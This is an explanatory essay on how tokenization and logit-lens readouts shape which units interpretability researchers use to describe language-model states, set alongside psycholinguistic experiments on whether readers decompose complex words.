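# Choosing the right units of analysis for reading concepts out of language models

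## What is a unit of analysis when we read a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To get from the text to a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Some researchers describe an internal state with a list of words, others with a list of "features" that a second program has picked out of the numbers. They may then count these words or features, or delete one and see what changes. A method's unit of analysis is the kind of piece it names, counts and intervenes on, such as a word or a feature.

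The default unit is the token, an entry in the fixed list of text fragments that a model takes in and puts out. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) criticizes research on transformers, the network design behind most current language models, for concentrating almost exclusively on single tokens. Researchers do so because a model already contains the machinery for turning an internal state into token scores, so reading out tokens takes almost no extra work. But engineers chose tokens to keep input sequences short and vocabularies finite, years before anyone used them to describe what a model had computed.

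### How a tokenizer cuts text

A network works on numbers, so text must first become a sequence of items from a numbered list. Single characters would make a short list but very long sequences, and a transformer's running time grows with the square of the sequence length (Oh, *Tokenization for LLMs*, university lecture slides). Using whole words would make English sequences about five times shorter, but no word list is complete. New words, names and misspellings missing from the list would all be replaced by the same "unknown" marker. Current models use something in between, with typical vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

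The usual way to build such a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to words. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. The paper illustrates this with four words and their counts: "low" (5), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Each word begins as its letters plus an end-of-word marker.

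The pair "e" + "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it and none is more frequent, so "es" is added to the vocabulary. "es" + "t" also occurs nine times, so the next merge gives "est", which then merges with the end marker. Next come "lo" and "low" with seven occurrences each, then "ne", "new" and the whole of "newest" with six. The ninth and tenth merges are "low" with its end marker and "wi". "Newest" is now a single token, while "widest" is still in three pieces, "wi", "d" and "est". The two words have the same grammatical structure and are split differently only because "newest" occurred twice as often. The unseen word "lowest" is split into "low" + "est", which happens to be how a linguist would divide it.

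The designer chooses only the number of merges, and the counting does not favor cuts at the edges of morphemes, the smallest parts of words that carry meaning or a grammatical function. Sennrich and colleagues hoped for pieces that carry meaning because they wanted to translate rare German words part by part. Of the 100 rare words they examined, 56 were compounds. They also conceded that some of the resulting cuts are opaque.

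Real tokenizers can split words in places that don't match their morphemes. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", although the morphemes are "patrol" and "-ing" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). OpenAI's GPT-2 splits "decomposition" into "dec", "om" and "position", while *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (Nair and Resnik, 2023) gives the morphemes as "de", "compos(e)" and "(i)tion". Some of these fragments are misleading, because "pat", "rolling" and "position" are English words whose meanings have nothing to do with the word they came from.

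Tokenizers rarely split words in ordinary English prose. Nair and Resnik ran GPT-2's tokenizer over the texts of two reading experiments and found that it split about 5% of the words, while a program that looks for morphemes split about 25%. The more common mismatch in such prose is therefore a word with several morphemes that the tokenizer leaves whole. Tokens fit other kinds of text less well. For Chinese, *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that tokens and word boundaries were misaligned 24.5% of the time with Llama 3's tokenizer and 24.9% with Hunyuan's, although Hunyuan's has ten times as many Chinese tokens. In program code, every tokenizer tested except Gemma's put punctuation in the middle of a longer token at least half the time.

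Standard byte-pair encoding also limits each token to a single word, because it splits text at spaces before it starts to merge. Oh describes a variant, SuperBPE, that drops this rule partway through. Phrases such as "by the way" and "for a living" then become single tokens, as does "of the", the first pair of words to merge in the lecture's example. The text then needs about a third fewer tokens. SuperBPE still merges by frequency, so a longer token is not necessarily more meaningful.

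### Residual stream, unembedding and the logit lens

Once the tokenizer has cut the text, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has its own residual stream, and a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier positions into later ones. The vector at the position of "rolling" at first encodes little more than that token. A few layers later, it can also carry information about the "pat" before it and the earlier part of the sentence.

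To make a prediction, the model multiplies the last vector by the unembedding matrix, a table of numbers with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, or 50,257 scores in GPT-2. A final step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

In 2020 a blogger asked what would happen if one did this early, and the result was the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied to GPT-2 layer by layer. With h for the vector at some intermediate layer and W for the unembedding matrix, the whole method is

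LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its last multiplication. The researcher sorts the scores and reads off the tokens at the top. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain the formula as a shortcut. The model's true output is

Output = LayerNorm(h + everything the remaining layers add) · W

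and the lens sets the middle term to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if processing stopped at that layer.

The first demonstrations used a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the words "model with 175", the top token at some intermediate layers was "million". After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at some layers and then "oregressive" at later ones, which correctly completes "autoregressive". A reader can make sense of "oregressive" only because "aut" is visible in the prompt.

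The matrix W has one column per token, so the logit lens has as many possible answers as the model has tokens. The model's output vocabulary therefore becomes the readout vocabulary, the list of names from which a method must choose when it describes an internal state. The logit lens on GPT-2 can never return "autoregressive" as one item, because the word is not a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a state that carries information about a black hole. A token-level lens can show "black" for this state, but that token would fit a state about black coffee equally well.

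Later lenses improved the scoring formula but kept the same list of tokens. The plain logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, and it gives little useful output on some models, including GPT-Neo. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns a correction for each layer. The J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, scores each token by how strongly a state disposes the model, on average across contexts, to produce it now or later. Both still finish by multiplying by W. Belrose and colleagues kept W because, when they tried to learn a new output matrix for each layer, training took longer and often ended with worse predictions. That is a sound engineering reason, but it leaves open whether the tokens on the list suit the contents of the vector.

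### Five ways to divide one phrase

Take the phrase "patrolling the Eiffel Tower", with tokens as Llama-2-7b's tokenizer makes them.

| Unit | The phrase in these units | What sets the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Token | pat / rolling / the / E / iff / el / Tower | Frequency counts |
| Morpheme | patrol / -ing / the / Eiffel / Tower | Meaning and grammar |
| Word | patrolling / the / Eiffel / Tower | Spaces, in written English |
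| Fixed phrase or name | patrolling / the / Eiffel Tower | A meaning that belongs to the whole |
| Larger concept | guarding a landmark | A person's judgement |

Nair and Resnik note a serious argument in linguistics that the word, seemingly the natural unit, has no definition that holds across all languages. Written Chinese, for example, doesn't put spaces between words. Feucht and colleagues instead use the lexical item, which is anything that functions as a single unit of meaning. The word "northeastern", the name "Neil Young" and the idiom "break a leg" are all lexical items, because nobody could predict their meanings from their tokens.

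Unlike the units above them in the table, larger concepts need not correspond to any stretch of the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a concept as a coherent unit of meaning that a human recognises, with examples ranging from "sports" to the counting of ranked-choice ballots. For the Eiffel Tower phrase, this broad definition would admit "Paris", "tourism" and "security work" alongside "guarding a landmark". Using concepts as units avoids the tokenizer's arbitrary cuts, but the choice of names for them is also quite arbitrary. The definition also excludes anything a model might compute with that no human would recognise.

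### Input units, represented units and readout units

Much confusion comes from using "unit" for three different things. An input unit is a piece of text produced by the tokenizer, and running the tokenizer is enough to find it. A represented unit is something the model's internal states distinguish and its later computation uses, and finding it takes experiments. A readout unit is a name that a tool can give, so researchers choose their readout units when they pick a tool, often without noticing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to judge automatically learned features, makes part of this distinction by separating the concepts that need explaining from the interpretable units used to explain them.

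The three kinds of unit are easy to confuse because a model uses the same list of tokens for its input and its output. GPT-2 even uses the same matrix, transposed, at both ends. But the units can differ even in simple cases. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, though both spellings presumably express the same concept. It splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Some evidence suggests that models combine such fragments into a representation of the whole word, a process that Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, and others call detokenization. If that happens with "northeastern", the input units are four fragments and the represented unit is one word, but a logit lens has no entry for that word and can only return other tokens. Someone who looked only at this readout could conclude that the model computes in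 fragments, but the readout would consist of tokens even if the model computed in words or whole ideas.

A concept's absence from the readout is also weak evidence that the model isn't representing it, even when a token for the concept exists. The logit lens post includes a test sentence that uses the word "plasma" and then sets up a repeat of it. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" at the end, but the lens ranks the token low there until the last layers. The network must have kept the information somewhere to copy it. nostalgebraist accordingly described the method as showing some of what is going on, and *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for non-experts, also warns that information a model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

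### The same question about people

Psycholinguists, who run experiments on how people process language, have argued for decades over a very similar problem. They disagree about whether someone reading "played" retrieves one stored entry or puts together "play" and "-ed". Embick, Creemers and Goodwin Davies, in *Morphology and the mental lexicon*, call this the most basic question about word structure and the mental lexicon, the store of words in memory. "Full decomposition" theories say that people take every complex word apart, "full listing" theories say that they take none apart, and "dual-route" theories say that it depends on the word. A 2016 editorial, *Morphologically Complex Words in the Mind/Brain*, summarizes the research as showing that adults use both storage and assembly.

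Interpretability researchers can borrow methods from psycholinguistics. Psycholinguists learned that printing "played" as one string doesn't prove that the mind stores it as one unit. They had to infer the represented units from behaviour, and they found that such inferences easily go wrong. In a priming experiment, for example, one word speeds up the recognition of another. "Play" may prime "played" because the two share a morpheme. But "cat" can also prime "dog", which is related in meaning but shares no morpheme with it. Embick and colleagues therefore insist on separating the effects of shared parts from those of similar sound and meaning. A model's vectors for "patrol" and "patrolling" may likewise be alike because the words are similar, rather than because the model represents a part they share.

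Nair and Resnik show that average results can hide the problems caused by a poor choice of unit. Researchers often use language models to predict reading times, on the theory that less expected words take longer to read. When a tokenizer splits a word, they add up the unexpectedness of its tokens. Nair and Resnik trained three simple models that differed only in whether they divided text into words, byte-pair tokens or morphemes. The three predicted reading times about equally well overall, but the token-based model did significantly worse on the words its tokenizer had split, and the morpheme-based model had no such weakness. Split words were too rare for this to show in the average, and a test of any token-based readout could miss the same problem for the same reason. These were small statistical models of English, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

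The parallel has limits. A human reader sees letters, whereas a model receives "pat" and "rolling" as two index numbers with no spelling attached. Researchers can also alter a model's internal state and run it again, which they can't do with a human volunteer. Still, Embick and colleagues argue that "decomposed or stored" is several questions, because the answer depends on what storing a word means and whether its morphemes are separate pieces or properties of a single entry. This applies directly to vectors, since a model might hold one vector for "patrolling" from which "patrol" could still be recovered.

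## Do people take complex words apart when they read?

English builds complex words in three main ways. Inflection changes a word's grammatical form, as when "play" becomes "played". Derivation makes a new word from an old one, usually by adding a prefix or suffix, as when "teach" becomes "teacher" or "brave" becomes "bravely". Compounding joins two words, as in "teacup". Prefixes and suffixes are both called affixes, and the part they attach to is called the stem. Some stems are not words on their own. For example, "rejuvenate" seems to contain the stem "juvenate", which nobody uses without "re-".

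Readers can't notice whether they retrieve a complex word whole or assemble it from its parts, because they recognise a printed word in well under a second. Psychologists therefore rely on small differences in response time, often 20 or 30 milliseconds (ms), averaged over many words and many people.

### Rejecting words that don't exist

The basic tool for studying this is the lexical decision task. A string of letters appears on a screen, and the participant presses one key if it is a word and another if it isn't, as quickly and accurately as possible. Taft and Forster (1975), in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*, designed their experiment around the invented strings that aren't words.

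Taft and Forster compared strings like "juvenate", the stem of "rejuvenate", with strings like "pertoire", which is "repertoire" without its first two letters but isn't a stem. People took longer to reject "juvenate" as a word than "pertoire", and longer to reject "dejuvenate" than "depertoire". Taft and Forster concluded that readers remove a prefix before they search memory, which psychologists call affix stripping. Given "dejuvenate", a reader strips off "de-", searches for "juvenate" and finds it, then needs extra time to establish that the two parts don't go together. Given "depertoire", the reader doesn't find "pertoire" and can answer "no" straight away. People were also slow to classify some real words that double as stems, as "vent" does in "prevent". This happened when the word was used more often as a stem than on its own.

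If readers strip prefixes before they recognize a word, they should sometimes strip letters that only look like a prefix. *Morphological Analysis in Sentence Reading* (1987) gives "relish" as an example. The theory predicts a delay for this word because removing "re-" leaves "lish", which is not a stem.

"Dejuvenate" and "depertoire" differ in many letters, so something other than the stem might explain their different results. In *Morphological Effects in Visual Word Recognition*, Dawson, Rastle and Ricketts (2017) used closer pairs, such as "earist" and "earilt". The first string in each pair combined a real stem with a real suffix, and the second changed one letter of the suffix. They matched the two sets of 30 strings for length, letter-pair frequency and the number of real words that resemble them.

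The 31 adults correctly rejected 94% of the strings like "earilt" but only 81% of those like "earist". Their correct rejections took 743 ms on average for the "earist" strings and 678 ms for the others. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds showed much the same pattern. Children aged seven to nine correctly rejected 70% of the "earist" strings and 80% of the others. Twelve- and thirteen-year-olds also made more errors on the "earist" strings, but neither of these younger groups was slower on them. The effect on speed therefore seems to develop during adolescence.

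Nobody has a stored entry for "earist", so the difference can't come from retrieving the whole word and then analysing it. Dawson and colleagues treat this result as evidence against theories that put whole-word retrieval first, though it is compatible with dual-route theories. Invented words are also a special case, because readers have only the parts to work with. Meaning influenced readers before they pressed the key, since all four age groups made more errors on strings whose parts make sense together, such as "trueness", than on strings whose parts don't.

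*It's hard to be talented* tests real words such as "talented", which looks like the past tense of a verb "to talent" that doesn't exist. People found these words harder to recognise than true inflected verbs such as "consulted", especially when the made-up words in the experiment had real stems, as "infanted" does. The resemblance to a verb shouldn't matter if readers simply matched "talented" to one stored string of letters. The paper proposes that people split off the "-ed" and then have trouble recombining it with a noun.

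### Masked priming and the brother/brothel result

A key press comes half a second or more after the word appears, which leaves time for guessing and checking. Masked priming gives access to an earlier stage. *Early decomposition in visual word recognition* (Marslen-Wilson, Bozic and Randall, 2008) used a version in which each trial began with a row of hash marks for 500 ms. A word in lower case, the prime, then appeared for 36, 48 or 72 ms. The target, in capitals, replaced it for 200 ms, and the participant decided whether the target was a word. The hash marks and the target mask the prime, so people usually don't notice it, and they aren't told about it.

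The experimenter compares response times to the same target after a related prime and after an unrelated one. If people recognise CLEAN in 510 ms after "cleaner" and in 540 ms after an unrelated word, the priming effect is 30 ms.

Rastle, Davis and New (2004), in *The broth in my brother's brothel*, used this method to test whether readers need a word's meaning to divide it. They compared three kinds of word pair. "Cleaner" is made of "clean" and a suffix, while "corner" only appears to contain "corn" and a suffix. "Brothel" begins with "broth", but the remaining "el" is not an English suffix. "Cleaner" and "corner" sped up recognition of CLEAN and CORN by equivalent amounts, and both effects were distinguishable from that of "brothel" on BROTH. "Brother" behaves like "corner" and primes BROTH.

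"Brother" primes readers to recognize "broth" more than "brothel" does, although both words begin with "broth" and neither is related to it in meaning. Shared letters and shared meaning therefore can't explain the difference, which seems to arise because "-er" is a suffix and "-el" isn't. Rastle and Davis, in *Morphological decomposition based on the analysis of orthography*, drew the strong conclusion that readers begin recognizing a word by rapidly dividing it into morphemes based on spelling alone.

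Marslen-Wilson and colleagues tested this using six kinds of word pair and 96 people, split into three groups that each saw the primes for a different length of time. The table gives the priming effects in milliseconds.

| Prime and target | What they share | 36 ms | 48 ms | 72 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scandal – SCAN | Spelling only | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| archer – ARCH | Apparent stem, unrelated meaning | 21 | 23 | 35 |
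| barely – BARE | Stem, moderately related meaning | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| bravely – BRAVE | Stem, closely related meaning | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| attach – GLUE | Moderately related meaning only | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| accuse – BLAME | Closely related meaning only | 13 | 18 | 19 |

Primes that could be divided into a stem and a suffix produced 30 ms of priming on average, and the other primes produced 13 ms. Among the divisible primes, closeness in meaning made no reliable difference. Pairs like "barely" and "bare" averaged 33 ms of priming, while pairs like "attach" and "glue", which are about as close in meaning, averaged only 8 ms.

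The contrast with pairs that share only spelling is less clear. Pairs like "scandal" and SCAN showed no significant priming at any single duration, but their overall effect of 13 ms was close to significant. Marslen-Wilson and colleagues concede that the evidence is clearer in French. In one French experiment, the invented word "rapidifier" primed "rapide" as well as the real word "rapidement", while "rapiduit", whose ending is not a French suffix, had no effect.

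### Does meaning matter from the start?

The claim that early division ignores meaning depends on experiments that found no difference in priming between words like "cleaner" and words like "corner". Feldman, Milin and colleagues (2015), in *Must analysis of meaning follow analysis of form?*, argue that the individual experiments could easily have missed a difference. When they pooled the experiments others had cited for the claim, transparent primes (those whose meaning follows from their parts, like "cleaner") produced about 10 ms more priming than opaque ones like "corner". The 2008 figures for "bravely" and "archer" show a gap of 13 ms at the 48 ms duration, but none in that direction at 36 ms.

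They also object to the choice of targets. CLEAN and CORN are different words, and in earlier experiments people responded about 20 ms more slowly to the opaque targets even after unrelated primes. The two priming effects therefore started from different baselines. Feldman and colleagues removed this problem by using one target for both kinds of prime. SNEAK, for example, followed "sneaky", which is related in meaning, or "sneaker", which isn't, or an unrelated word. They tested 194 students at five prime durations and obtained these average response times in milliseconds:

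| Prime duration | Unrelated prime | Opaque prime (sneaker) | Transparent prime (sneaky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 ms | 680 | 667 | 661 |
| 48 ms | 696 | 690 | 660 |
| 67 ms | 701 | 681 | 653 |
| 84 ms | 698 | 672 | 660 |
| 100 ms | 699 | 682 | 674 |

People responded faster after the transparent prime at every duration. The advantage was only 6 ms at the shortest duration, but Feldman and colleagues also found significant differences at durations of 34 and 48 ms when they tested each in a separate experiment. They conclude that readers use spelling and meaning together from the earliest measurable point. In their statistical model, the effect of meaning grows steadily with time. In the raw averages, however, the advantage peaks at about 30 ms in the middle of the range of durations and then falls to 8 ms.

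Defenders of a spelling-only first stage reply that meaning becomes available very quickly and feeds back into that stage before the participant responds. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because fast enough feedback would produce much the same response times as simultaneous processing. The design of the experiment is a better reason for caution. Feldman and colleagues deliberately included many trials with identical primes and targets, because earlier work had found that such lists increase priming by meaning. Their participants may therefore have relied on meaning more than readers usually do.

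Their experiment also had no pairs like "brothel" and BROTH, so it can show that related meaning adds to priming, but not whether an apparent suffix has its own effect. Feldman and colleagues suspect that opaque words are closer to "brothel" than to transparent words, and they cite a French study in which skilled readers showed as much priming from "flexint", which has no suffix, as from "flexent", which has one.

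*The Role of Semantic Context in Early Morphological Processing* describes an experiment that put another word before the masked prime, as in "crop", "farmer", FARM. The first word's relation to the target changed how much opaque words such as "witness" primed their targets (here, WIT), but not how much transparent words such as "farmer" did. Opaque words still primed their targets after an irrelevant first word such as "tulip", so they can prime without help from meaning.

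Affix stripping can't explain every kind of masked priming. Embick and colleagues cite experiments in which "fell" primed FALL more than the similarly spelled "full" did. "Fell" has no affix to remove, so the reader must connect it with "fall" in some other way.

The dispute is still open. *Sand, Sandpaper, and Sandwiches*, a study of compounds, summarizes the earlier literature as finding comparable priming from "farmer" and "corner". Together, the experiments are good evidence that an apparent suffix matters even when the meanings are unrelated. They are much weaker evidence for Rastle and Davis's claim that the division is based solely on spelling, since meaning often has an additional effect by about 50 ms.

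### Evidence from brain recordings

Response times are an indirect measure, because they reflect everything that happens before the key press. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces and can track that activity millisecond by millisecond. About 170 ms after a word appears, MEG detects a response called the M170 from a region at the base of the brain that is involved in recognising letter strings.

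*Early Form-Based Morphological Decomposition in Tagalog* (Wray, Stockall and Marantz, 2022) reviews earlier studies which found that the M170 response varies with the transition probability from stem to word, which is the probability of a whole word given its stem. This probability is 1 for "vulnerable", because "vulner" occurs in no other word, and lower for "teacher", because "teach" has several continuations. The M170 follows this probability for "teacher" and also for "brother", as if "brother" were "broth" plus "-er", but not for "brothel". The response to "winter" also resembles the response to simple words, since "wint" is not a stem.

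One of these English findings is hard to explain by spelling alone. "Vulnerable" and "sausage" both end in what could be a suffix, and neither leaves a word when that ending is removed. Yet only "vulnerable" produces the M170 response seen for complex words. According to the explanation Wray and colleagues report, "vulnerable" has the grammar and meaning of other "-able" adjectives, whereas "sausage" doesn't fit any English rule for adding "-age". If so, something beyond letter patterns affects the response within about 170 ms.

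Most of this work concerned suffixes, but Wray and colleagues studied Tagalog, which also builds words in other ways. It can insert an affix inside the stem ("tawag" becomes "tinawag", "called"), put an affix around the stem ("karuwagan", "cowardice"), or repeat the stem ("araw-araw", "everyday"). Twenty native speakers did a lexical decision task during MEG recording, and the early response varied with transition probability for all three types. The brain can therefore detect a word's structure even when an affix splits the stem.

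Words that only looked complex gave mixed results. "Gonggong" (a kind of fish) and "musmos" ("naïve") both seem to repeat a syllable, but neither contains a real stem. Tagalog has a sound rule that turns "o" into "u" in some positions, but it doesn't always apply to true repetitions, so the two copies can match. The rule doesn't apply to "gonggong" either, though it does to "musmos". The analysis suggested that, of these two types, readers decomposed only words like "gonggong". Readers also seemed to decompose words like "bintang" ("accusation"), which has "in" where an inserted affix would go but leaves no stem when "in" is removed. The researchers had predicted the opposite, based on English "winter". These results are based on correlations between brain activity and word statistics. They indicate that the brain registers the relation between a stem and a word, but not that it looks up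 two separate entries.

Brooks and Cid de Garcia (2015), in *Evidence for morphological composition in compound words using MEG*, studied what happens after readers split a word into its parts. Participants saw two words in turn and read the second one aloud. They started speaking sooner when they had just seen the first part of a compound, as in "tea" before "teacup" or "hog" before "hogwash". "Spin" before "spinach" didn't help in the same way. The first word was plainly visible for 300 ms, so the result provides little evidence about the very early stages of reading.

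In the recordings, from 15 people, transparent compounds such as "teacup" produced more activity than simple words in the left anterior temporal lobe between 250 and 470 ms after they appeared. Opaque compounds such as "hogwash" produced no such increase. Earlier research had linked this area to combining words into phrases such as "red boat". The natural interpretation is that readers identify the parts of both kinds of compound, but combine the parts' meanings only when doing so gives the meaning of the whole word.

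Evidence also comes from reading disorders in which some people, after a stroke, overlook the letters on one side of a word. Friedmann, Gvion and Nisim (2015), in *Insights from letter position dyslexia on morphological decomposition in reading*, describe seven Hebrew readers with this problem who often left out affixes on the neglected side but never letters of the root. The damage affects an early visual stage of reading, so the word's structure must already influence that stage.

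Friedmann and colleagues studied 12 Hebrew readers who swap letters in the middle of words (as when an English reader takes "cloud" for "could") but rarely at the edges. If readers removed an affix before working out the order of the letters, the root letter beside it would become an edge letter and stay in place. But letters next to inflections and derivational affixes moved as often as other middle letters. Letters next to "the" or "and", which Hebrew writes as part of the following word, almost never moved. Friedmann and colleagues infer that readers register letter order first, find morphemes soon afterwards, and then treat attached function words, unlike inflections and derivational affixes, as separate words.

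### Dividing a word and storing it in parts

Even if readers divide "archer" into "arch" and "-er", memory may not store it in two pieces. Its meaning suggests that it doesn't, because an archer is not someone who arches. Marslen-Wilson and colleagues tested whether priming reflects division during reading or storage in memory by reversing the order of their pairs. If priming came from a morpheme that two entries in memory share, "brave" should speed up BRAVELY but "arch" should not speed up ARCHER. With primes lasting 48 ms, the effects were 21 ms and 20 ms respectively. The effect of "scan" on SCANDAL was only 7 ms, which was not significant. They conclude that masked priming mostly reflects how readers divide the letters while recognizing a word, and reveals little about how memory stores the word.

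Visible primes give better evidence of how words are stored, and their effects usually depend on meaning. In their review *Morphological Processing as We Know It*, Amenta and Crepaldi report general agreement that when people hear the prime or see it for at least 70 ms, related meaning is either necessary for priming or makes it much larger. German may be an exception. *Take a stand on understanding* describes experiments in which "umkommen" ("perish") primed "kommen" ("come") as strongly as "mitkommen" ("come along") did, although participants could see the primes clearly. The similar-looking prime "kämmen" ("comb") slowed their responses to "kommen". German readers seem to reach the stem of a complex verb even when the stem adds nothing obvious to the verb's meaning.

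Irregular verbs pose the opposite problem. Embick and colleagues point out that forming a past tense involves two steps, combining a verb with a past-tense feature and giving that combination a spoken form. For "played", both steps can follow a rule. For "gave", a theory can keep the first step and drop the second, so that the grammar treats the word as "give" plus past tense but the form "gave" is retrieved whole from memory. "Gave" would then be complex in its representation even though no reader could divide it into a stem and a suffix. Readers do divide "archer" into "arch" and "-er", although the word is probably simple in memory. If "arch" shows up early in a language model's processing of "archer", it could likewise be a by-product of dividing the input.

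Embick and colleagues' warning about the causes of priming applies to affixes as well as stems. In one experiment, people recognised "trees" faster after hearing "crimes" than after hearing "crime" or the similar-sounding "cleanse". The cause could be a grammatical feature for the plural, the final sound, the idea of more than one thing, or some mixture of these.

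## When do people store whole words and phrases?

Readers may split "archer" and still keep an entry for the whole word in memory. The strongest claim about such entries is full listing, the view that memory contains every complex word a person knows. Psychologists usually trace it to a 1983 chapter by Brian Butterworth. *What Language Disorders Reveal About the Mechanisms of Morphological Processing* (Manouilidou, Nerantzini and colleagues, 2021) describes its supporters as claiming that word structure plays no role. That claim is hard to reconcile with the priming effects of "corner" and the slow rejections of "earist". Full listing also can't explain by itself how people understand a complex word they have never encountered.

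Hélène Giraudo and Jonathan Grainger proposed a milder whole-word view, in which morphemes still play a role, but a later one. *The Salience of Complex Words and Their Parts* (Giraudo and Dal Maso, 2016) defends this view. Seeing "hunter" activates all the stored words that resemble it, and these compete. Each also activates a more abstract unit for its word family, such as the one "hunter" shares with "hunt", and that unit sends activation back to the words in the family. "Hunter" can therefore prime "hunt" without the reader first splitting "hunter" into parts. Because family units tolerate changes in form, the same mechanism could explain why "fell" primes "fall".

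Invented words are the main difficulty for this view, since "rapidifier" primed "rapide" even though it has no stored entry to link it to a word family. Giraudo and Dal Maso point to a different French result, in which "dénom", which combines a real prefix with "nom" ("name"), primed "nom" no better than "danom", which has no prefix. Shared letters may therefore have been enough to produce the priming. But this result concerns only prefixes, and shared letters can't explain the effect of "rapidifier", because "rapiduit" also begins with "rapid" and didn't prime "rapide".

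### The logic of frequency tests

People recognise common words faster than rare ones, and psychologists use this to study what people store in memory. A complex word has at least two relevant frequencies. Its surface frequency is how often that exact form occurs, and its base frequency is how often its stem occurs across all words. The counts below are fictional and are per million words of text.

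| Word | Surface frequency | Base frequency |
|---|---|---|
| sadness | 30 | 100 |
| boldness | 2 | 100 |
| vagueness | 2 | 10 |

If readers look up only whole words, they should recognise "sadness" faster than "boldness", but "boldness" no faster than "vagueness". If they look up only stems, they should recognise "boldness" faster than "vagueness", but "sadness" no faster than "boldness". If they use both, both differences should appear. Comparing "sadness" with "boldness" tests for storage. Their stems are equally common, so if readers recognise "sadness" faster, they must remember something about the combination of stem and suffix.

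Experiments have found effects of both surface frequency and base frequency. Giraudo and Dal Maso cite many studies in which people responded faster to words with common bases when surface frequency was the same. In *Psycholinguistic studies of word morphology and their implications for models*, Feldman and Milin (2018) review larger analyses by Baayen, Wurm and Aycock, in which people classified printed or spoken words or said them aloud. Higher surface frequency sped up responses in all four tasks, but the effects of base frequency were less reliable. A common base could slow people down when the complex word was itself common.

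Giraudo and Grainger extended the test to masked priming. The common French word "amitié" ("friendship") sped up recognition of "ami" ("friend") more than the unrelated but similarly spelled "amidon" ("starch") did. The rarer "amiable" had no such advantage over "amidon". The base frequency of the primes made no difference. These results favour a whole-word first step, since a reader who strips suffixes should find "ami" just as easily in the rare word. A later study found priming from rare words and even from invented ones, but Giraudo and Dal Maso object that it lacked controls like "amidon" and so can't separate the effect of a shared morpheme from that of shared letters.

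Frequency tests have weaknesses even when the controls are good. A word's own occurrences count towards its base frequency. In the fictional example, "sadness" accounts for 30 of the 100 occurrences of "sad", while "boldness" accounts for only two of the 100 occurrences of "bold". Excluding these leaves 70 for "sad" and 98 for "bold", so the bases no longer match. Results can also depend on which made-up words the experiment uses. Feldman and Milin describe a study in which a frequent base helped people answer correctly when the made-up words had invented stems such as "milph", but not when they had real ones such as "mirth".

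A more basic problem is that surface frequency also measures how often two parts have occurred together. Someone who always splits "sadness" into its parts could still have had more practice joining "sad" to "-ness" than "bold" to "-ness". So an effect of surface frequency is good evidence that people remember something about the combination, but they may not store it as a single unit.

### Sicherheit and Sauberkeit

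Brain responses can test for whole-word storage without comparing common words with rare ones. German turns adjectives into nouns with the suffixes "-heit" and "-keit", much as English uses "-ness" and "-ity". "Sicher" ("secure") becomes "Sicherheit" and "sauber" ("clean") becomes "Sauberkeit". Swapping the suffixes gives the non-words "Sicherkeit" and "Sauberheit". Hanna and Pulvermüller (2014), in *Neurophysiological evidence for whole form retrieval of complex derived words*, played all four forms to German speakers and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes.

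They measured the mismatch negativity, a brain response that occurs when a rare sound interrupts a series of identical ones. It usually appears within 100 to 200 ms, even when people are paying attention to something else. In earlier experiments, familiar words produced a larger response than similar made-up words, presumably because a stored word has a memory circuit that adds to the activity. But grammatical combinations produced a smaller response than ungrammatical ones. The usual explanation is that the first part of a familiar pattern has already partly activated the second. So if listeners store "Sicherheit" as a whole word, it should produce a larger response than "Sicherkeit", and if they combine its parts by rule, it should produce a smaller one.

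The participants watched a silent film while "sicher" played repeatedly, with "Sicherheit" or "Sicherkeit" after every three to five repetitions. In another block, the stem was "sauber". Hanna and Pulvermüller spliced the same recordings of "heit" and "keit" onto both stems. Each suffix occurred in one real word and one non-word, so the suffixes' sounds could not explain a difference between words and non-words. They analysed data from 26 participants.

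Both real words produced larger responses than the matching non-words between 135 and 175 ms after the suffix began (p = 0.005). A similar difference between 40 and 80 ms was not significant (p = 0.086). Real words and non-words did not differ reliably at 230–270 ms or 340–500 ms. The result for "Sauberkeit" is more surprising, because two-syllable German adjectives ending in "-er" usually take "-keit". If people stored only exceptions, they would store "Sicherheit" whole and build "Sauberkeit" from its parts, but both words showed the same pattern of responses relative to their non-words.

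Hanna and Pulvermüller conclude that people retrieve such words whole. They also cite the larger responses to the more common "Sicherheit". This second argument is weak, because the difference was between the two "sicher" forms and the two "sauber" forms, non-words included. "Sicher" is also much more common than "sauber" (about 118 occurrences per million words against 16), so the frequency of the stem could explain the difference equally well.

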